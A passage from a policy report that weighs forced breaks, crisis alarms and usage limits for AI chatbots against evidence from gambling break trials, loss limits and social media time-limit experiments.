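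Participants had agreed to the break, and most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The benefit may come from asking friends and colleagues for help again, which a ten-minute pause after midnight can't reproduce. The commercial result is encouraging for OpenAI but uncertain. Participants who took the longer break said they used AI less afterwards. About half of the sample shared their usage records, which showed no significant difference but varied too much between people to rule out a sizeable drop in use.

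Abrupt restrictions drive some people away. In 17 of the posts Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, teenagers said they had quit or cut back because Character.AI had become too censored. One left when the filters began blocking hugs. Another grieved for deleted characters while admitting that the dependence had been unhealthy. All the posts predate the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors.

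Someone who quits a product because it has become boring may be better off, but in six posts, users described trying similar sites, where the guardrails might have been weaker. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion and left completely after an update made it more distant. The user felt rejected and grieved. Whether the user's life improved afterwards is unknown.

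### Most alarms would be false

A detector for a rare condition will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm, even if it is quite accurate. OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both error rates are assumptions. Out of a million weekly users:

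- 1,500 show signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them
- 998,500 don't, and the detector flags 9,985 of them

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, are true. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | True alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Detector catches only 50% | 750 | 9,985 | 7% |
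| Detector wrongly flags only 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Signs are ten times as common (1.5%) | 13,500 | 9,850 | 58% |

A companion app whose users are more often in distress could therefore have far more accurate alarms than ChatGPT with the same detector.

The 1% in this example is per user per week. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would perform much worse, because someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. (This assumes independent errors, whereas real errors probably cluster around certain people and topics.) Heavy users, who bring in the most revenue under per-message pricing, would get the most false alarms.

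Safeguards can miss serious content as well as raise false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some content got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such misses.

An interruption can be justified even if the alarm that triggers it is wrong 88% of the time. In the earlier example, a forced break was worthwhile for society if the user's risk of serious harm was above about 1 in 66,000. Since 12% of flagged users actually show signs of suicidal planning, interrupting everyone flagged is worthwhile for society if the risk among that 12% is above roughly 1 in 7,800. The company gains only if their risk is above about 1 in 230. These figures assume, as before, that the break prevents 10% of serious harm.

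Human review could protect users from false alarms, but it would be expensive. With 800 million weekly users, the starting example would produce about 9 million alarms a week. If reviewing each one took five minutes, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

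One way to limit the harm from false alarms is to make the first response mild. Professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* described how clinicians ask about a person's plan, intent, means and previous attempts, and become more concerned with each yes. A chatbot could ask similar questions before it changed models or ended a session, so the many people flagged by mistake would get just one unnecessary question.

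### At the peak, at the next pause, or earlier

The next natural pause might be a finished task, a thank-you or a goodbye. The comparison below rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody has tested these options against each other.

| Timing | Protection | Lost use |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak | Reaches people in immediate danger, though many won't be receptive | The rest of the session, and perhaps the customer if she feels rejected |
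| At the next pause | Probably gets more attention, but comes too late for some and never comes for others | Very little, because the user was about to stop anyway |
| Before the peak | Can slow the growth of reliance and arrange help in advance | Little for a notice or a setting, much more for a long break |

Waiting protects people better if the gain in receptivity outweighs the harm that happens in the meantime. Let *e₁* be the fraction of harm that an intervention averts at the peak, *e₂* the fraction of the remaining harm that it averts at the pause, and *d* the fraction of harm that happens before the pause. Waiting is better when

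e₂ × (1 − d) > e₁

If an intervention averts 10% of the harm at the emotional peak and 20% of the remaining harm at the pause, waiting is better as long as less than half of the harm happens before the pause.

Waiting could also remove much of the commercial conflict. In the earlier example, extra cancellations accounted for 50 of the 52 cents that the company lost by interrupting. Suppose the company instead intervenes at a pause, after a fifth of the harm has happened, and this averts 20% of the remaining harm and causes no cancellations. The company would then profit from intervening at any risk above 1 in 80,000, instead of 1 in 1,900. It would therefore intervene at 00:40, when Dana's email is finished and her risk is 1 in 50,000. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that nobody cancels is optimistic.

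At 01:50 the company should respond at once, but it can do so without ending the conversation. The chatbot can ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, stay with her while she contacts someone, and find out what makes that difficult. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* draws on respondents and experts to reach a similar view: a chatbot should make the user more prepared to take a positive step, usually towards another person, and less likely to take a harmful one. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes a sensible but untested "compassionate completion standard" for closing such conversations without abandoning the user.

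Gentler interventions aren't always better, either. A user in *Beyond the Single Turn* preferred blunt refusals to soft ones because she could at least tell that a guardrail had stopped her. She suggested a "listening mode" in which users could keep writing but the chatbot would stop replying in its usual voice. This would preserve some usage, and the company could be open about the change.

Acting before the peak fits Vecchione and colleagues' finding that reliance builds up over weeks, but a company would have to look for the right pattern. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people who considered themselves dependent on chatbots differed from others in how often they used them, but not in how long their sessions lasted. A timer that resets with each conversation would miss someone who opens the app forty times a day for three minutes at a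 time.

Users can also arrange help while they are calm. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets them do this, but only if they know about it and set it up in time. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis. OpenAI could offer it to every new user during registration with almost no drop in usage. The hot-cold empathy gap is a problem here too, because people who feel fine may not expect to need the feature.

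A company could randomly assign users at moderate risk, like Dana at 01:15, to a check-in either immediately or at the next pause. It would need to count cancellations and also ask users days later how they were and whether they had contacted anyone. It couldn't ethically delay help at 01:50 for a comparison, so evidence about the most dangerous moments will probably remain weaker.

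## What do forced breaks and limits in gambling show?

Gambling operators have interrupted thousands of paying customers mid-session, for randomly assigned lengths of time, and let researchers publish the results. These operators also stand to lose more money from interruptions than chatbot companies do, so gambling is a strong test of whether interruptions ruin a business. *Market overview* (2026), from Great Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, reports that online slots players lost an average of £3.82 per session early in the year, in sessions averaging 15 minutes. That is about £15 an hour, compared with the upper limit of 7 cents an hour worked out earlier for companion apps.

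### Whose losses pay for the industry

An operator's revenue is what customers stake minus what they win back. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed a year of records from 139,152 British accounts at seven online operators. The top 1% of customers by amount staked provided 37.4% of revenue, while the bottom half provided 0.5%. The study's average losses imply that customers in the top 1% lost about £10,300 each over the year on average, and those in the bottom half about £2.80.

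(Forrest and McHale ranked by stakes because roughly a tenth of customers finished the year ahead. In a ranking by losses, the biggest losers also have to cover those winnings, and their share of revenue can come out above 100%.)

Account records don't show who has a gambling problem, so estimates for this group usually depend on surveys. A study for the State of Connecticut (2024) surveyed 5,259 adults, plus 2,847 from an online panel, and classed 1.8% of adults as problem gamblers. They accounted for 21.5% of the money lost on legal gambling and 51% of the money lost on sports betting. Another 4.9% of adults were "at risk". Including them raises the share to 70.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on who counts as having a problem.

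| Place and data | Group | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, account records | 1% of customers who staked the most | 37% |
| Great Britain, account records | 5% of customers who staked the most | 67% |
| Norway, account records | 1% of customers who lost the most | 18% |
| Connecticut, survey | 1.8% of adults with gambling problems | 21.5% |
| Connecticut, survey | 6.7% of adults with problems or at risk | 70.6% |
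| Finland, survey | 2.8% with gambling problems | 19% |

The survey figures are less reliable because people remember their gambling badly. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 Australian bettors who estimated their results for the past 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

Heavy spenders and problem gamblers also overlap only partly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports that nearly half of the problem gamblers in the Finnish survey were among the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most, but only 29% of those top spenders had a gambling problem. An operator that interrupted all of its top spenders would therefore mostly interrupt people without a gambling problem, and it would put about half of its revenue at risk.

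### Pop-up messages

The mildest tool is a message that the player can dismiss. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) summarises two earlier studies of messages that appeared during online slot play. In the first, which covered about 50,000 gamblers, a simple message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, and fewer than 1% of the players who saw it stopped. In the second, the message also included a comparison with other players and a suggestion to set a limit. More than twice as many players stopped, but still under 2%.

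ChatGPT's break reminder is a message of this kind. People chatting may be easier to persuade than people who have just played 1,000 slot games, but the gambling results give little reason to expect the reminder to have much effect. They also suggest the reminder costs a company very little.

### Forced breaks

The earliest experiment suggested that breaks could backfire by increasing the craving to gamble. In *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015), 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Students reported more craving after a three-minute break than after no break, and the most after an eight-minute break.

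The students weren't playing for real money, though, and 15 minutes is probably too short to produce the trance-like absorption that breaks are meant to end. Having to wait for something may also make people want it more for a few minutes without making them spend more on it later.

*The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) studied 7,190 players on Norwegian video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines. The terminals imposed a 90-second break after an hour of play. The interrupted players spent more over the next 24 hours than similar players who had stopped just short of the hour. But the comparison players had chosen to stop and the interrupted players had not, so the two groups may have differed before the break.

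Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, avoided this problem by assigning breaks at random. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned operator, already stopped online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. For five weeks in 2020, it gave some players longer breaks and gave some a logout button. The trial covered 21,129 players and 156,989 breaks. The waiting times in this table start at the end of the break, when players were free to continue.

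| Forced break | Median wait before playing again | A quarter waited at least | Median change in stakes, hour after against hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (existing rule) | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20% |
| 90 seconds, logout button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes, logout button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes, logout button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17% |

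The 15-minute break worked much better than the other two. The forced pause was longer, and players also chose to wait longer after it ended. Even so, after half of these breaks, the player was gambling again within about 22 minutes of the interruption.

Stakes fell by about a fifth after the breaks, whatever their length, so the craving found in the laboratory didn't show up as heavier betting. This was probably because the breaks interrupted unusually intense sessions, and an extreme hour is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Showing some players how much they had staked, won and lost that day made no significant difference to how long they stayed away.

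*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same trial, compared "hurried" players with the rest. Before the trial, the typical hurried player resumed play about 10 seconds after a break, and the typical unhurried player after 84 seconds. The 15-minute break lengthened hurried players' pauses by 1,863% and unhurried players' pauses by 966%, and the researchers conclude that it had a stronger effect on the hurried group.

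The percentages are misleading, however. Applying them to the starting times gives a pause of a little over 3 minutes for a hurried player and about 15 minutes for an unhurried one. The break therefore added less time to the pauses of the people who were most eager to continue.

Most of the effect disappeared when Norsk Tipping went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks still took noticeably longer pauses.

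The commercial result is more striking. About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the trial, so the longer breaks apparently didn't drive customers away. By a rough calculation, the trial was large enough to detect a rise in departures of about one percentage point, which is the rise assumed in the earlier chatbot example. But one bet in the following ten weeks is an undemanding test of loyalty. Norsk Tipping also has a legal monopoly on most of its games, so a customer who was annoyed had few legal places to go. (Auer works for neccton, a player-tracking company, so he has a commercial interest in tools of this kind.)

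Auer and Griffiths studied a longer break in a competitive market. In August 2021, the online operator Skillonnet began locking British customers out for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. The change affected few people, but ten deposits in a day is a much stronger sign of trouble than an hour of play. Among customers who reached ten deposits, the share who made no more that day rose from 27% to 68%, and the share who stopped betting until midnight rose from 0.1% to 45%.

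Part of this effect is automatic, since a customer locked out after 11 p.m. couldn't gamble again that day. The break seems to have protected people only for that evening. The next day, customers were about as likely to deposit as before the change and slightly more likely to bet, and three weeks later their spending was no different.

The forced break didn't visibly drive away Skillonnet's customers. Of the 333 people locked out in its first week, 163 (48.9%) were still betting about three weeks later, versus 124 of 301 (41.2%) in a similar group before the change. Auer and Griffiths swap these percentages in their discussion and conclude that the break harmed loyalty, but the counts in their results show higher retention with the break. The two groups gambled in different months and weren't randomly assigned, so the apparent gain in loyalty could easily be chance.

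### Why waiting may change nothing

Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, explain the theory behind breaks. Arousal narrows a gambler's attention, and this narrowing is rewarding because it shuts out distress from the rest of life. A break should end this state and let the gambler notice the time and money spent.

But when the break starts, the player is still distressed and still wants to escape that feeling. Harris and Griffiths also cite a theory that interrupting a driven behaviour can make a person feel worse, because they feel tension until they complete it. On either account, a player who watches a 90-second countdown ends the break feeling much the same as when it began, or worse.

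The Norwegian follow-up fits this explanation. Players who waited for the countdown to finish started again soonest, and those who logged out generally stayed away longest. But people who log out are probably ready to stop anyway, so the random assignment of the logout button is a fairer test. The button lengthened pauses by 24%, which is only a few seconds because the typical pause was about half a minute. Longer breaks also led more people to log out. Fifteen-minute breaks may work better than five-minute ones mainly because fifteen minutes is too long to wait at a screen.

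Short breaks can be useful. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes a laboratory study by Parke and colleagues in which a three-minute break slowed the betting of 74 regular gambling-machine players during long losing runs. Slower betting would reduce losses even if everyone kept playing.

If an app locked Dana out for five minutes at 01:15, she would probably lie there with her phone in her hand, thinking about the same man. A lock that offered something else to do, such as messaging a friend, would be more likely to change her state, as would one long enough for her to fall asleep.

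### Limits that players can't override

A break postpones gambling, whereas a loss limit can end it for the month. Players can often set their own limits, but a review cited by Auer and Griffiths found that relatively few do, and that such limits reduce spending only modestly. The review found the results of Norway's compulsory limits promising.

Advice and voluntary limits require the player to decide, either during play or beforehand, when the danger seems remote. A binding limit works regardless of the player's state, including on people who don't believe they have a problem.

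Norway has several gambling limits. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2019 records of 39,995 Norsk Tipping customers. Customers could lose no more than NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) a month across all games, or NOK 2,000 if they were under 21. Two kinds of gambling terminal also had their own, much lower limits.

| Game | Monthly loss limit (NOK) | Forced break per hour | Mean loss in the year (NOK) | Largest loss in the year (NOK) | Share of losses from top 1% |
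|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multix terminals | 2,700 | 10 minutes | 5,441 | 32,400 | 6% |
| Belago terminals | 4,400 | 5 minutes | 8,153 | 53,690 | 6% |
| KongCasino (online) | 20,000 | 90 seconds | 5,274 | 115,928 | 16% |
| Bingoria (online) | 20,000 | 90 seconds | 1,154 | 94,995 | 36% |

The largest loss on Multix is exactly twelve times the monthly limit, so at least one player apparently lost the maximum every month of the year. The limit must have restrained that player, and a lower one would have restrained them more. The monthly limit also explains much of the difference in concentration, because nobody on a Multix terminal could lose as much as the heaviest losers online.

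Norsk Tipping still made money from its customers under the limits. The average losing player lost about as much on Multix as on KongCasino, although the two games may attract different people. Rossow and colleagues can't separate the effect of the limits from the effects of longer breaks or having to travel to a terminal. But the breaks alone probably didn't spread losses so evenly, given how quickly people returned in the trial.

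Under a limit of this kind, a ten-minute break costs Norsk Tipping nothing if the player is going to lose the full NOK 2,700 by the end of the month anyway. Some players do reach the limit. Hopfgartner and colleagues saw breaks jump on 1 May 2020, which they explain partly by heavy players returning after using up their April allowance. In the decision rule, *m* falls to zero for the heaviest players, who are the most likely to need the break.

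Other countries have chosen weaker or narrower versions. Forrest and McHale describe Germany's €1,000 monthly limit on deposits for online sports betting, which applies across all licensed operators. Belgium's €200 weekly limit applied to each website separately, so a player who reached it could open an account elsewhere. Germany also requires a five-minute pause after an hour of online slots. If German players behave like the Norwegians in the trial, half of those pauses will interrupt play for less than seven minutes in total.

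Banks can also offer limits that cover every operator. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a bank promoted its spending limits and gambling blocks to customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. A bank can interrupt gambling without giving up gambling revenue, so it doesn't face the operator's conflict of interest.

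### Slower games and smaller stakes

Great Britain has mostly regulated the games rather than players' total losses. Since 2021 each spin of an online slot has had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and operators may not offer features that speed up or automate play. Adults have been able to stake at most £5 a spin since 9 April 2025, and those aged 18 to 24 at most £2 since 21 May, according to the law firm CMS's *Gambling Law Reform Tracker*.

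Together these rules limit how fast anyone can lose money. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour and stake £7,200. Forrest and McHale found that operators kept 4.2% of the money staked on online gaming, so the expected loss at full speed is about £300 an hour, or £120 for a younger player. That is still a lot of money, and the rules allow a player to lose as much again in the next hour.

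The rules have coincided with rising revenue. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that stakes, speeds and session lengths fell after the design rules, while slots revenue continued to increase. It found no sizeable shift to other gambling products. From January to March 2026, the fourth quarter under the stake limits, slots revenue was £773 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Accounts in use rose by only 6%, so revenue per account also rose.

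Average play may explain why the industry could absorb the limits. A typical session has 124 spins in 15 minutes, or one every seven seconds, so the minimum spin time seldom matters. If operators keep 4.2% of stakes, the average loss of about 3p a spin implies an average stake of around 70p, far below the £5 limit. The limits therefore mostly affect a small number of very fast or expensive sessions. Those sessions matter a great deal to the people playing them, but Britain's totals can't show whether those players are now losing less.

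The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%, but some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, which may account for some or all of the fall. There is also no comparison group. Slots revenue rose by 12%, but it might have risen more without the limits, in which case they did cost the operators money.

Better evidence should come from the research organisation NatCen, which is evaluating the stake limits along with other reforms. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026. Later revenue figures will be harder to interpret because the tax on online gaming rose from 21% to 40% in April 2026, according to Pound Sterling Live's *UK Gambling Industry Faces Tighter Regulation as Taxes Rise*. An operator used to keep 79p of each pound its customers lost and now keeps 60p, so interrupting a customer costs it about a quarter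 less. But the tax rise may also lead some operators to pursue their remaining revenue more aggressively.

The main worry about all binding rules is that players will move to unlicensed sites. Forrest and McHale warn that strict limits could send the biggest spenders to operators with no protections, and that effective limits would make the British businesses unviable at their present size. Researchers could not see what players did on other companies' sites in any of the break trials, so a Norwegian who took a 40-minute pause may have spent it resting or gambling on a foreign site.

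Since April 2025, British operators have also had to pay a levy that funds research, prevention and treatment. Online operators pay 1.1% of their revenue, and a sponsored article on BusinessCloud put the total raised at £120 million. The levy helps to repair harm but gives operators almost no financial incentive to prevent it, because they pay the same rate on money lost by addicts as on money lost by contented customers. A levy on chatbot companies would have the same weakness if it depended only on revenue.

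### How operators treated their best customers

British operators must also look for signs of harm and act on them. This duty is the closest parallel to an emotional-state trigger in a chatbot, because the company has to judge from customers' behaviour whether to step in, including with those who bring in the most money.

Gambling operators' safeguards failed badly in two large cases. In 2020 Betway agreed to pay £11.6 million over its handling of high-spending "VIP" customers. According to the Gambling Commission, one customer had lost more than £4 million in four years without adequate intervention. In 2023 businesses in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million. One customer had opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

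Betway had the information to notice that its customer might need help. An operator that gives someone VIP treatment has already identified them as a heavy gambler, and it uses much the same records to decide who gets a bonus as it would to decide who needs help. But intervening can be expensive. If a customer loses £1 million a year, and a phone call about their losses raised the chance of their leaving by only ten percentage points, the call would cost the operator £100,000 a year in expected revenue. Cases like these become public because the regulator found a breach, so they don't show how the average operator behaves. But the Gambling Commission says it continues to see such problems in its casework, and that customers in financial trouble may keep receiving promotional offers if nobody identifies them.

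Operators contacted customers about their gambling 5.2 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up 32% on the year before. Most of these contacts were automated, and the number made directly by staff fell by 9%. Several operators had refined their detection systems, so they may have been reaching more people in the early stages of trouble. They may also have been sending more of the messages that fewer than 2% of players act on, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

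### What carries over to chatbots

The finding most relevant to chatbot companies is that customers tolerated interruptions. Neither the 15-minute break in Norway nor the hour-long lockout in Britain visibly drove them away, although both stopped people while they badly wanted to continue. This is a reason to doubt that a short break would cause even the one percentage point of extra chatbot cancellations assumed earlier. However, Replika's and ChatGPT's users were angriest when the companion itself seemed to have changed, and gambling has no equivalent of that because a slot machine is the same after a break as before it.

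Chatbot users can also switch services more easily than Norsk Tipping's customers. Norsk Tipping checks every online customer's identity and applies one limit to all of that person's play. A user who reaches the limit on one companion app can open another within a minute, and no system adds up the hours across companies. A phone's operating system could add them up, much as a bank can limit payments to every gambling site.

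Consumer spending on AI is about as concentrated as Norwegian gambling, where Rossow and colleagues found that the top tenth accounted for 52% of losses. But the biggest AI spenders mostly buy tools for work, and a flat subscription, like the Multix limit, already caps what a company can earn from one person in a month. Apps that sell messages or credits without a spending cap are much more like casinos. The British experience with VIP customers should cause the most concern about these apps, and a monthly spending limit would be easy to apply to them.

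It is much less clear what a limit on conversation should count. A gambling loss is recorded to the penny, and the same number measures the operator's revenue and a large part of the customer's harm. A regulator can cap losses at a figure such as NOK 2,700 and know that nobody will lose more. Gambling's other harms, such as depression and broken relationships, are as hard to measure as anything that happens to Dana, but regulators can act on the money lost before those harms appear.

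Minutes and messages don't work the same way, because two hours with a chatbot may leave one person calmer and another more isolated. Stopping someone by mistake also has different consequences. A gambler loses some entertainment and probably saves some money, whereas Dana could lose the help she is getting.

Skillonnet's lockout may therefore be a better model for chatbots than Norway's hourly break. The lockout began after ten deposits in a day, which few customers ever reach. A chatbot company could watch for a similarly rare pattern, such as a user who tries to leave but comes back many times in one night, and offer her help along with the pause. The company would still have to ask her later whether she felt better, because it would have no account balance to check.

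## What do time limits and prompts on social media show?

Social media companies can measure how much a safety feature would hurt their business before launching it, by testing it on a random group of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The public knows about some safety tests only because of leaks and lawsuits. Lawyers and campaigners often chose which passages to publicise, so the record may make the companies look worse than a random sample of their documents would.

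### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

By default, TikTok prompts teenagers when they have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Kentucky sued the company in 2024, and reporters obtained parts of the complaint that were meant to stay secret. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint alleges that in an experiment the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, which was still 47 minutes above the limit.

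TikTok allegedly judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was public trust gained through media coverage. The company also planned to "revisit the design" if the tool reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have left the average at about 98 minutes, still far above an hour. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok did not return to the issue after finding that the prompt had little effect.

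TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks" its evidence, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal TikTok documents show prioritization of traffic over well being* (2024). A 10% threshold could also have an innocent purpose, since companies often set limits like this to catch a feature that goes wrong. But the same article quotes a TikTok project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", so the small effect probably did not disappoint the company.

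A prompt that teenagers can get past also relies on their self-control. In a complaint, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes TikTok material describing younger users as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". The company has the technology for firmer limits and uses it in China. According to a complaint by the State of New Jersey (2024), young people who spend too long on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, have to wait five seconds between videos, and some can use the app for only 40 minutes a day.

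In the decision rule, *m* and *e* are probably both very small for TikTok's prompt, so it loses the company little and averts little harm. If a company keeps the safety features that barely reduce use and redesigns the rest, it will end up with many that users ignore, even if nobody intended that. OpenAI could keep ChatGPT's dismissible break reminder for the same reason.

A feature like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact may protect people without reducing use, but for a time limit, reducing minutes is the whole point.

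### Instagram without like counts

Instagram tested a change that might have cost it more. From 2019, in an experiment called Project Daisy, it hid the number of likes on other people's posts, though users could still see the likes on their own. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the aim was to "depressurize" the app, especially for young people. The results were among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper, reproduces them.

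| Measure on Instagram | Change with like counts hidden | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 |
| Time spent | −0.29% | ±0.24 |
| Daily users | −0.09% | ±0.07 |
| Comments | −2.13% | ±0.70 |

The estimated fall in revenue was more than three times the fall in time spent, although the margin of error on revenue is wide. People saw about as many advertisements as before but clicked on fewer of them. Perhaps high like counts had made some posts look more worth clicking on. Anyone who estimated the cost of Project Daisy from the fall in time spent would have underestimated it. Companies that put advertisements in chatbots could overestimate or underestimate the cost of an intervention in the same way.

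The benefits were modest too. After seven weeks, younger users in the test cared slightly less about how many likes they got (2.80 versus 2.92 on the survey's scale) and compared themselves with others less often (2.44 versus 2.64). But they reported feeling about as good while looking at their feed as those who could see the counts (3.51 versus 3.52). The discussion paper somewhat overstates these results when it credits the project with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Users did say that hiding the counts would make Instagram better for them, but they also found it harder to tell which posts were popular.

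Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked it. A later internal document discussed blocking the launch because the feature missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on. The company said that some people benefited from not seeing the counts and others found it annoying.

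That explanation fits the survey, but a 1% loss of revenue would also explain the decision. If annual revenue were a hypothetical $20 billion, Instagram would lose $200 million a year to a feature that left teenagers feeling no better about their feeds. Leaving the feature off by default let Instagram take credit for it while avoiding most of the loss. It also meant that the teenagers who worried most about likes had to find the setting themselves.

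### What users choose for themselves

TikTok and Instagram measured the effects of interventions the companies chose, while *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested what people would choose for themselves. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly selected group could also set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the following day, and in most cases people couldn't override them immediately.

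Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set one that restricted their use and kept it until the final weeks. Being able to set limits reduced use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. That percentage reduction is more than ten times the one from TikTok's prompt, although these adults had volunteered for a study and TikTok's teenagers had not. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues think the effect would have been smaller without this help.

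A second random group was paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using an app less therefore makes it easier to keep using it less, which economists call habit formation. From both results, the researchers estimated that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

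Losing 31% of use would be far more serious for an advertising business than any effect of Project Daisy, but it would be an extreme outcome. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that offered limits only to people who wanted them would keep most of its hours of use.

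Companies might even make money by selling time limits. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limit tool. The tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, so they valued it at about 55 cents for each hour avoided. By the estimate given earlier, companion apps earn at most about 7 cents an hour from their customers, so some users might pay more for a limit than the company would lose by providing it. But people may not want to buy a limit from the company whose app they are trying to use less, and other developers already sell apps that limit use.

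Some participants could extend their limits only after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. According to the brief, if temptation fades quickly, a person who has to wait will make a choice closer to what they really want. But in Norway's gambling trial, players usually resumed within a minute after a 90-second break. Norsk Tipping imposed those breaks on everyone, whereas the Americans had chosen their limits in advance, so the delay reminded them of a plan. For Dana, a two-minute wait before extending her own midnight limit might work better than a longer break she didn't ask for.

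Using social media less made people feel only slightly better. The payments improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, while the effects on happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. In Meta's own 2020 research, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). They knew they had given it up, so their expectations may have affected their answers. But ending the research left Meta with less evidence about how Facebook affects its users' mental health.

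Newer research examines when an interruption works, as well as whether it does. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) looks at how a person's situation affects interventions against endless scrolling, and *Can't Stop* (2026) extends this to short videos and differences between people. Both start from the observation that most tools treat every user alike. *Can't Stop* also cites a test in which disabling features such as infinite scroll made people 21% less distracted. Disabling these features removes the temptation, so users don't have to resist it at a bad moment.

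Platforms already offer plenty of tools to people who look for them. Meta defended its record in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) by listing some of the nearly ten tools it had launched since 2018, including a mode that mutes most notifications. Allcott and colleagues point out that people rarely use such tools, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. They suggest that governments could require platforms to regularly invite users to set a limit, or to set default limits that users can change. Limits were popular in their experiment, which suggests that many adults would accept an invitation.

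### Short tests can get the cost wrong

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks. Some safety and quality features look worse after two weeks than after a year.

In the most relevant example, a test that lasted more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues, citing Meta's account, report that these users spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. People who get only useful notifications may be less likely to turn them all off.

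Meta has reported similar results at Instagram. Meta (2022) described a substantial cut in notifications with no decline in engagement, and *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reported a further cut and a higher click rate. The higher click rate is weak evidence of a benefit, because dropping notifications that people ignore raises it automatically.

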